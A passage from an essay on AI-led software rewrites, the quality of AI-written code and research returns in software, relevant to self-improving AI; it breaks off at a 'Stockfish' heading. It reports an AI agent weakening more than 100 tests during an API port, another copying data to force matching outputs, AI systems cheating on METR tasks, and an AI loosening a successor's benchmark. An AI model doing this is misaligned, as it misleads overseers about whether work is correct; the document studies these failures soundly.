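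Microsoft succeeded in replacing the old Windows with a redesigned system, but the full replacement took thirteen years, which the company could afford because it was still earning money from the old one. In 1988 it hired Dave Cutler to build the new operating system, Windows NT. Cutler had already led work on two operating systems at another company, so he met Brooks's condition. NT came out in 1993. It was far more reliable than the old Windows at keeping a faulty program from crashing the whole computer, and today's Windows still descends from it. But NT had to run most of the old programs, and Microsoft kept selling the old line to households until 2001.

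### Personal computing in 20,000 lines

Alan Kay, who had led the team behind the Smalltalk language at Xerox in the 1970s, tried to find out how much of ordinary software is dispensable. From about 2007 to 2012, his Viewpoints Research Institute ran a project called STEPS, short for Steps Toward the Reinvention of Programming. It aimed to build a whole personal computing system, from the documents on the screen down to the hardware, in about 20,000 lines of code. Commercial systems and their applications came to something like 100 million lines, about 5,000 times as many.

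The team's main technique was to invent a small language for each kind of problem. Internet standards, for example, contain diagrams of how a packet of data is laid out. The team wrote a program that could read those diagrams as code, and its basic networking software then took fewer than 200 lines. Its graphics software took fewer than 500 lines, while conventional libraries use tens of thousands for the same work. By the end of the project, Kay was using its document editor to give talks.

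The STEPS team did not finish the lower layers, so the demonstration still ran on an existing Smalltalk system and an ordinary operating system. It also did not have to open files that other people had made over thirty years or support thousands of printer models. Some of the 100 million lines that STEPS did without are waste, but others are needed for this kind of compatibility. The project could not tell which were which, because it had no users to report what was missing.

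STEPS is good evidence that experts can shrink some parts of a system by a factor of 10 to 100. But it measured lines of code, which is evidence about the maintenance burden and hardly any about run-time waste. Short code can also take a long time to find. If ten people had spent six years on exactly 20,000 lines, each would have averaged little more than one line per working day. An AI that could do this kind of thinking quickly might shrink a lot of software, but the core of a language model's training code is already short, so it would find little to shrink there.

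Having no users is an advantage for companies too. Tomasik thinks startups exist partly because they have less legacy software and institutional baggage than big companies, so they can innovate faster. He adds that a self-improving AI could set up "virtual startups" inside itself to try radical changes, though it might need a while to prove a new idea and then move the old systems over to it, as happens in the economy. Startups also look better in hindsight than they should, because most fail and people forget the failures. An AI could run a hundred such experiments and keep only one, but it would need to be able to tell which one had worked.

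### How an automated rewrite works

If AI agents copy features a hundred times as fast as the human team in the invented example, they catch up with the old system in about six days instead of 30 months. Catching up is 150 times faster, more than the 100 times by which copying sped up, because the old system has time to gain only two new features.

Undocumented fixes are harder to deal with, and Danjou's distinction between rewriting from scratch and porting is useful here. A port translates an existing program into another language and keeps its behaviour, including the odd cases. Danjou agrees with Spolsky about rewrites but thinks ports now take little effort. His company moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust, a language he cannot write, in more than forty separate changes that took about a month of review.

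A much larger port followed in May 2026. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and its 535,496 lines were in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. Bun had a steady supply of crashes and memory leaks as a result, many of which Rust's compiler would have rejected. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days. The same general procedure serves for most ports:

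1. **Specification.** Sumner spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. Agents then went through every data structure and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last.
2. **Tests from the old system.** Bun's test suite makes about a million checks. It is in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions.
3. **A trial.** The agents translated 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.
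4. **Parallel agents.** Sumner ended up with four copies of the code and 16 agents working on each. In an earlier attempt the agents had begun undoing one another's work within two minutes. Two other agents reviewed every change. They saw only the new code, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
5. **Comparison of outputs.** Engineers run both versions on the same inputs and trace every difference to its cause.
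6. **Switch-over.** They move the users across and keep the old version ready in case something breaks.

The reviewers caught faults that the compiler had accepted. In one, the new code asked a library to close a connection shortly afterwards but freed the memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. By July the Rust version was running inside Claude Code on what Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, believed were millions of devices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had reason to present the port favorably, but wide use without an outcry is decent evidence that it works.

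Sumner deliberately made the new code look like a line-by-line translation and left its improvement for later. That preserved both the knowledge in the old code and its architecture. A port is safe because developers can compare it with the old program, but that comparison becomes less useful as they change more of the design. So the easiest and safest kind of AI rewrite removes very little legacy design.

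### When the tests pass and the copy is wrong

The comparison in step 5 can matter more than all the tests, as Anthropic found when it moved its Messages API from Python to Rust. Customers and Anthropic's own products reach Claude through this API. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, but can be harder in a live system because users rely on quirks that no test covers. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the verification that followed took months.

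*Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the details. In April the new version passed about 98 per cent of its tests but gave the same result as the old one for only about a quarter of real requests. While porting the tests, the AI had weakened more than 100 checks, so they no longer caught errors reliably. Engineers then sent live requests through both versions and compared the two at every stage. Claude agents fixed the differences, and engineers reviewed each fix. An engineer rejected one fix in which an agent had simply copied a missing tool description into the files to make the outputs agree.

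Anthropic moved its public traffic to the new version in September. It uses about 70 per cent less processor time and over 80 per cent less memory, gains of about 3.3 and 5 times, and Claude Code's users wait about 20 per cent less for the first part of a reply. These savings matter a lot to a company whose API traffic had grown 1,800-fold since early 2024, but they amount to only about half an order of magnitude, in a layer that does none of the model's own arithmetic. Engineers already knew that Rust was faster than Python, and the AI made it practical to switch.

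Other companies have reached the same conclusion about cost. GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agents in 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says the company could not have afforded this before agents. Engineer's Codex lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies now replacing large parts of their code. These examples don't show whether the replacements will be easier to maintain in five years.

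### A compiler from scratch

AI agents have also built a large program without translating an old one. In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. One programmer would have needed more than forty years at the nine lines a day that Omohundro calculated for bigger programs. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three processor families and passes 99 per cent of most standard test suites.

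Claude's compiler is also clearly worse than GCC, the free compiler it would replace, which programmers have been improving since 1987. GCC produces faster programs with all its optimisations off than Claude's compiler does with all of its own on. The 16-bit code that a PC needs to start up came out at over 60 kilobytes, above the limit of 32, so Claude's compiler hands that part to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix such faults, but the agents' own code had become hard to maintain within a fortnight. Near the end, new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

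The agents had no internet access, but they could compare their compiler with GCC, the old system they were rebuilding. When they began on the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random few with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those few files, so each agent could look for a different bug.

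Opus 4.6 is several models old now, and a newer one would probably get further. But Spolsky would have predicted this result, since most of what the new compiler lacks is what thirty-nine years of patches added to GCC. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he concluded that rewriting and translation are becoming work for AI, which makes design and judgement more important.

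### The enormous theorem

Mathematicians have a better check than comparison with an old system. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small core program checks each step against the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs like any other software, but that people have written the core several times in different languages, so a mistake in one version is unlikely to be in the others. An agent can't get a faulty proof past such a checker by being persuasive, and the check doesn't depend on what earlier mathematicians had in mind.

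The largest rebuild with this checker so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was finished, but then needed a 1,221-page patch, published in 2004, to close a gap, as 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) recounts. A few of them set out to write a cleaner version by hand and were still part-way through in 2015, according to Thomas's *Rewriting the enormous theorem*.

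In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished formalizing the Enormous Theorem in Lean after 24 days. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions that an author forgot to state, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Another 34 departures from the published work were more serious. The worst was in a proof from 1986, which relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). 虎嗅's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that Axiom repaired it with a new theorem, working with two of the mathematicians who know the proof best.

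An agent told only to match the old proof would have copied the 1986 mistake. Lean exposed the mistake because it checks each step against the rules of logic, not against the original text. Still, the old proof counts against the expectation that a patched structure will be unsound. A hundred people had worked on it for decades and nobody had ever checked the whole, yet its conclusion held after repairs.

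The rebuilt proof is correct but untidy. It has nearly 2,900 lines of code for every page of the original, and more lines in total than the Linux kernel. Anthropic needed 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's next project turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Lean accepts long, clumsy proofs as well as elegant ones, so the agents had little reason to be brief.

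Lean also checks only the statement it is given. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, together with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but readers who took it as a guarantee of the paper were trusting an argument that no computer had checked.

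### What could check a rebuilt AI

All these projects had a reference to check their work against: the old program, a rival compiler or the rules of logic. An AI that rebuilds parts of an AI system has a good reference for some layers and a poor one for others. The times below are rough guesses for a large laboratory.

| What the AI rebuilds | Possible check | Time for one check | What the check can miss |
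|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel | The old kernel's answers, and a clock | Minutes | Tricks that fool the clock |
| Training code | The old code's learning curve on the same data | Hours to days | Faults that both versions share, or that random variation hides |
| A learning method | Prediction error in small training runs | Days | Effects that appear only in large models |
| A whole model | Benchmarks, then use by the public | Months | Anything that nobody thought to test |

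New versions of kernels and training code should do what the old ones did, only faster, so the methods of the Bun and API projects also apply to them. Formal proofs could also help. A Lean proof that a training program computes the right average error would have ruled out the bug that Unsloth publicised, provided someone had specified that average correctly.

A new learning method, however, is supposed to produce different results from the old one, so a different answer may be an improvement or a defect. Nobody can write "a better AI researcher" as a statement for Lean to check, so laboratories have to measure whether a new method is better. These measurements are noisy, since two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights end with slightly different errors. Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun have to repeat their runs to show that a record was not luck. This is easy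 with runs of 77 seconds, but repeating a three-month run is very expensive.

Slow checks also limit how many designs an AI can try one after another. In a year, an AI can learn from 8,760 checks that take an hour each, but from only four that take three months each. More copies of the AI wouldn't shorten a training run, and they would need more chips to do more runs at once. Small runs are faster but can mislead. A laboratory that had judged the transformer only on small models might have dropped it.

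An AI might also weaken the check itself. The agents that weakened more than 100 of the API's tests were probably just trying to get them to pass, and engineers found out because they had the old API to compare with. If an AI loosened a benchmark for its successor in the same way, the successor would score well, and there would be no old system to check its answers against.

Unlike Netscape, AI laboratories can train a new model while the old one still earns money, and drop the new one if it disappoints. But users get attached to the quirks of models too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with a model that scored higher on its tests, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

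## Whether AI-written code is cleaner than human code

When an AI rebuilds part of a system, a person or another AI will later have to change its code. The argument about shoddy patches assumes that an AI would clean up its creators' messy code and add little messy code of its own. Since 2024, enough AI-written code has entered public software projects for researchers to test this assumption.

### What counts as clean code

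One measure is duplication, the share of lines that nearly repeat other lines in the program. The library's calculation of fines would count if it were copied into the monthly report. Another measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a function, which is one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions in it. A function that checks whether a card begins with 9 and whether a title contains "laptop" has a complexity of 3. Programmers commonly treat anything above 10 as a warning.

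Defects are harder to count because some go unnoticed. Researchers often use static analysis, in which a program reads code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. Some of these are errors, such as using a variable that doesn't exist. Most are code smells, signs that the code will be hard to maintain, such as an unused variable. Teams can also track how often they have to reverse or urgently repair a change after releasing it.

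A programmer can improve most of these scores without improving the code, for example by splitting one long function into ten meaningless pieces. So some researchers ask a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, whether they would accept ("merge") a change. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, counted a change as mergeable only if it worked, had adequate tests and documentation, followed the project's formatting rules and wasn't verbose, brittle or hard to read.

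### After a project adopts an AI tool

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. Projects that use it often keep a file of instructions for the agent, and the file's date shows roughly when they started. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used these files to find 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared changes in these projects with changes over the same period in 1,380 similar projects without Cursor.

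In the first month, Cursor made projects add three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but that gain was gone after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30 per cent and complexity by 41 per cent, and both increases lasted. More code brings more complexity, but He and colleagues found that complexity still rose significantly after accounting for the pace of work. They also found that the added warnings and complexity later slowed the projects down, an effect that Lehman predicted but the glibc researchers couldn't detect.

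Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, and they used early agents. Some of the slowdown may also have come from enthusiasm wearing off. But DORA, a long-running research programme on how teams deliver software, found a similar trade-off. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that DORA linked AI adoption to higher throughput and greater instability, which includes releases that fail and need repair.

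Individual changes look less bad. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis to compare the code before and after 302,600 changes, each signed by one of five AI tools, in 6,299 projects. About 9 per cent of the changes introduced at least one problem. The tools added 432,748 code smells and removed 439,817, so by this measure they left the projects very slightly tidier. But they added more errors than they fixed, and added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. In one case an agent passed along a variable called "cache" that it had never defined, which crashed the program whenever that code ran. A maintainer removed it 42 days later.

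The latest version of the code still contained 22.7 per cent of the problems that the tools introduced. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old as for those less than three months old, so people may fix most of them early and leave the rest. That would fit the pattern Selvanayagam and colleagues saw in admitted shortcuts.

Liu and colleagues didn't analyse human changes in the same way, so their figures can't be used to compare the cleanliness of AI and human code. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sets out a direct comparison but has no results yet. Agents will redo fixes that people made before 2021, without seeing the human versions, and the team will compare how fast technical debt builds up from release to release. The team expects the agents to do worse. However, the fixes are old and public, so the agents may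 have seen some of them in training.

### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding tests ask an agent for one change to a program that people designed, so the agent never has to build on its own design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, each split into three to eight rounds, for 196 rounds in all. In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches Python files. The tool has to support two more languages in the second round and another three in the fifth. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the tool then has to rewrite much of it. Each round starts with the agent's previous code but without the conversation that produced it, and the agent never sees the tests.

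Their measure of tangled code is called structural erosion. Every function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, where a function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67 per cent. The other score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns.

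The 15 models averaged 68 per cent for erosion and 44 per cent for verbosity, compared with 34 and 19 per cent in 473 Python projects by human programmers. Erosion increased over the rounds in 77 per cent of the agents' runs, and over time in 53 per cent of the human projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240, writing nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of handling them all with one helper function.

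The evidence that the agents' code was more eroded than people's is more convincing than the evidence that it eroded faster. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but each agent step was a whole new set of requirements, while each human step was the gap between two changes sampled from a project's history. The agents' programs were also new and small, so a single bad function could account for most of the score. But people's small hobby projects were no more eroded than famous ones, which makes it less likely that size explains the whole difference.

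### Passing the tests and getting merged

Maintainers may reject code that passes its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The study focused on changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told which changes were AI-written. They approved only 68 per cent of the human changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

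Some of the refused changes were badly written, but others didn't fix the bug or broke something else. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise after a review, so the result underestimates what agents could do with a second try. The models dated from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) has since advised against using the benchmark because the answers may have been in the models' training data. Such contamination should have made the agents' changes more like the accepted ones, so it doesn't explain the gap.

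Tests can also be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this fault in several coding benchmarks. It seems to have mattered little here. METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests for 27 bug reports, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one of the reports.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on maintainers' judgement. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero. A language model grades softer qualities such as readability. Lu, Pan and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin.

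One of their examples shows how an agent creates a patch. The task was to send every warning in a program through a new function, LOG_WARNING. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same today because LOG_WARNING also prints to the error stream. Like the rule about cards beginning with a 9, the shortcut depends on this fact, which nobody wrote down. If somebody later makes LOG_WARNING write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen.

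### METR's trials with developers

Messy code can still save time. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI saved time for 16 experienced developers working on mature projects they knew well. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They believed that AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent.

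That result is now out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new participants took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some of the people who gained most from AI.

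Both trials measured only how long a task took to finish, not what happened afterwards. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. If AI saved one developer an hour but the next developer had to spend two extra hours as a result, the trials would still record a gain.

### Why agents leave patches

Language models learn to program partly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* points out that models may therefore have improved less at work that is harder to verify. Suppose two models in training have to exempt the library's staff from fines. One adds the line about the 9, and the other gives every record a proper "type of member" entry. Both pass the tests and earn the same reward, though the patch took far less work and had fewer chances to go wrong.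 The patch causes trouble only when the library merges with its neighbour, which is too late to affect the reward. Some models go further, and METR reported in June 2025 that AI systems were increasingly trying to get impossibly high scores on its tasks by cheating.

An agent can also hold only a limited amount of code in its working memory. At roughly ten tokens a line, Bun's half a million lines come to about 5 million tokens, so a model that can hold a million tokens could read only about a fifth of the code at once. If it doesn't look in the right place, it may write a function that already exists.

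An agent that starts each session without its earlier conversations can also lose the reasons for its past decisions, and then commit what Parnas called "ignorant surgery" on code it wrote the day before. Notes in the project help only if the agent recorded the right things.

Messy code used to build up more slowly because people took a long time to write code and somebody usually read it. Liu and colleagues report that the public record of Carlini's compiler contains 3,957 changes by Claude and nearly 500,000 added lines. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours to read them all, which is more than a year of full-time work.

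### What agents can do to remove them

Agents can also keep tidying code after a person would have stopped, which suits them to maintenance. The small net reduction in code smells shows that they already do some of this. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes Devin taking on jobs that engineers never get to, such as moving a codebase to new software. The large AI-led ports to Rust are similar work.

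An agent can search a whole codebase even when it can't read all of it. If the library's second programmer had asked an agent to find every place that used the 9, it could have listed the report and the fines program in seconds. It would have found the lock on the staff door only if it had access to the contractor's code.

Before it cleans up old code, an agent can also write the hundreds of tests that people never wrote, though some of these may check nothing. Lu and colleagues guard against this by running the agent's new tests on the old, faulty program and rejecting any set that the old program passes. A laboratory could do the same with every repair its agents make.

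### Newer models and stricter instructions

Orlanski and colleagues told three models which kinds of clutter to avoid. With GPT-5.5, erosion fell from 49 to 21 per cent, well below the average for human projects, but the model also passed fewer rounds. The instructions mostly made the code start cleaner without slowing its decline. Across the prompts they tried, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points a round. At that rate, a 13-point lead over human code would last about ten rounds.

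Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public scoreboard, has results for later models. "Effort" is a setting for how long the model works on its answer.

| Model | Rounds passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high effort | 9% | 70% | 43% | $2.53 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 15% | 49% | 32% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid clutter | 9% | 21% | 21% | $1.68 |
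| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14% | 70% | 35% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 13% | 50% | 24% | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13% | 47% | 24% | $7.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 15% | 70% | 23% | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16% | 56% | 16% | $3.87 |
| Average of 473 human projects | | 34% | 19% | |

The newer models write much less padding, and code from GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort is less verbose than the average human project. But they still put too much code into a few large functions. At medium effort, code from Opus 5.5 and Astra is as eroded as Opus 4.5's was. The share of rounds passed understates the quality of the programs, because a round counts only if the code passes that round's tests and all earlier ones. Opus 5.5 passed the core tests in more than 70 per cent of rounds.

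Scores on FrontierCode have risen faster. In June 2026 the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 per cent on the 100 hardest tasks. By October Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 per cent on a revised version, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Cognition has since moved its public scoreboard to version 2.0, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes. It seems to be easier for a model to write a single change that satisfies a maintainer than to keep a program in good shape through eight rounds.

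### What would make an AI tidy

When Opus 5.5 worked longer than it does at medium effort, its code's erosion fell from 70 to 50 per cent. But each round cost four times as much and the model passed slightly fewer of them, so a laboratory in a hurry would have little immediate reason to pay for the cleaner code. The library's programmers faced the same trade-off. Replacing people with an AI therefore doesn't remove the temptation to patch code instead of cleaning it up.

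Training could teach agents to write code that is easier to change. A developer could have one agent write a program, have other agents make five further changes to it, and reward the first agent according to how little work those changes took. Each exercise would take several times as much computing, and the agents might find ways to cheat at this too, but the method doesn't look impossible. So the performance of present agents is poor evidence of what a later AI would do if it were trained to keep code maintainable over years.

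Messy code might also be less of a problem for a more capable AI. An agent that can update forty copies of a rule in a minute has much less trouble with the duplication than a person who has to find them all. Measures designed around human readers may therefore exaggerate the burden on an AI. Still, mess does seem to hinder today's agents. In *SlopCodeBench*, the average cost of a round more than doubled between the first and the last, even as the agents changed a smaller share of the code, although part of the increase came from the programs getting bigger. Carlini's agents also kept breaking their own compiler.

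For now, a laboratory that lets agents write research code at full speed without cleaning it up risks repeating what happened to the projects that adopted Cursor, which produced more at first and then worked more slowly on a more complicated system. The risk is greatest in the tools around the model and smallest in the kernels, as Lehman's reasoning also suggests.

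## How software and research progress have scaled with effort

A self-improving AI would have to keep finding improvements after people and earlier AIs had found the easy ones. Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder in fields from farming to microchips, and a few kinds of software have records good enough for the same calculation.

### The growth law and *r*

The standard model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well as to whole economies:

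growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is efficiency, *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up as effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast the problems get harder as efficiency rises. The returns to research effort are the ratio *r* = λ/β.

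Suppose 100 researchers improve a program's efficiency by 40 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Once the program is 16 times as efficient as at the start, harder problems halve the researchers' pace to 20 per cent a year, because 16^0.25 is 2. The laboratory then needs 400 researchers to get back to 40 per cent. Efficiency has doubled four times while the staff has doubled twice, so *r* is 2.

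If the laboratory never hires anyone, the first sixteenfold gain takes 10 years and the next takes 20. If it hires fast enough to keep the pace at 40 per cent, each gain takes about 7 years. In this model, a team of fixed size slows down as the problems get harder, but it never stops making progress.

When effort grows at a steady rate, *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. If λ is 1, the law gives the same power law as McNerney and colleagues' model of random search, with β in place of γ*d*.

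### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that problems get harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and found it falling sharply in a wide range of industries, products and firms. Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

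Their *Online Appendix* (2019) gives values of β for many fields, assuming λ is 1. The table uses a version that allows for a possible fall in graduates' average talent as more people went to college.

| What improved | Period | β | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| US farming | 1970–2007 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| The US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| US corn yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

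Moore's law is the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, yet it has by far the highest *r* in the table. Chip density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. Each doubling of density made the next about 15 per cent harder, which compounded to a factor of 18 over so many doublings. Doubling corn yields, by contrast, made further percentage gains at least 14 times as hard. A large fall in research productivity can therefore mean either that a field is nearly exhausted or that it has made a great deal of progress.

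Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell eighteenfold if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues measured progress in percentages for chips but in years of life for medicine, which makes the cases hard to compare.

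This is a fair complaint about the title, but it matters less for self-improving AI, where percentages are the right way to measure efficiency gains. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, whether efficiency rose from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200.

The figure for the whole economy has a more serious weakness. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data from 1948 to 2014 and got an *r* of about 0.25, close to the original result. But the number of researchers and the economy's productivity rose almost in step, so the 67 yearly figures contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect.

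### Brooks's law

Adding people to a project usually increases output less than proportionally, so λ should be below 1. Brooks gave an extreme version in *The Mythical Man-Month*: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The people who know the project have to stop and train the newcomers, somebody has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep each other informed. Doubling a team from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 45 to 190.

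Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. The law applies to projects with a few months left, but over several years most newcomers become useful. Research fields have the milder problem that people duplicate one another's work or chase the same few good ideas. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns from adding effort at any one time.

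Copies of an AI would avoid some of these problems, since a copy of an agent that already knows a project needs no training. But copies can still duplicate work, as the agents that wrote Carlini's compiler did, so copying doesn't make λ equal to 1.

### Solvers

One of the longest records of software progress concerns solvers for planning problems. In a linear program, the goal is to find the best plan within set limits, for example how much of each product a factory should make with the steel and labour it has. In a mixed-integer program, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline schedules, which makes the problem much harder. Companies pay well for fast solvers, and two commercial ones, CPLEX and Gurobi, have many versions that researchers can compare on the same computer.

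Mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 problems, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The true gain was probably larger, because the tests cut off any run that took too long, which made the older versions look faster than they were. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from software between 1991 and 2015, and a 570,000-fold speedup from hardware over almost the same period. Multiplied together, these give a speedup of about 450 billion, so a problem that would have taken 14,000 years at the start might take a second at the end.

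A software gain of almost six orders of magnitude is good evidence that a system can contain enormous waste even when experts have every reason to make it fast. But the waste was in the method, and better solvers removed it mostly by ruling out more of the possible plans without checking them, which is different from cleaning up code.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the progress of these solvers to decades of small improvements to many parts rather than to any single technique. For language models, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain to two changes. Still, one release of a solver brought an almost tenfold speedup by itself. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a chart where this jump is labeled "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The programmers had added cutting planes, extra conditions that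 exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. The mathematician Ralph Gomory had published a way to generate them in 1958, but for decades most experts thought it useless in practice.

An AI that could read a field's whole literature and test every neglected idea might find other backlogs like this, but once it had used them up, it would need new ideas.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) compared software and hardware progress in SAT solvers, programs that solve true-or-false puzzles such as 3-SAT. One team ran modern solvers on a computer from about 1999, and the other ran solvers from about 1999 on a modern computer. The two teams solved similar numbers of puzzles, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), so twenty years of better software had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

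Other software has improved much more slowly. Solvers for ordinary linear programs became only about nine times as fast between 1998 and 2018 on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites a survey of many families of algorithms in which, for large problems, close to half had hardly improved in decades, while about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency. People tend to study fields with impressive records, so the famous cases probably make progress look easier than it usually is.

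### Stockfish

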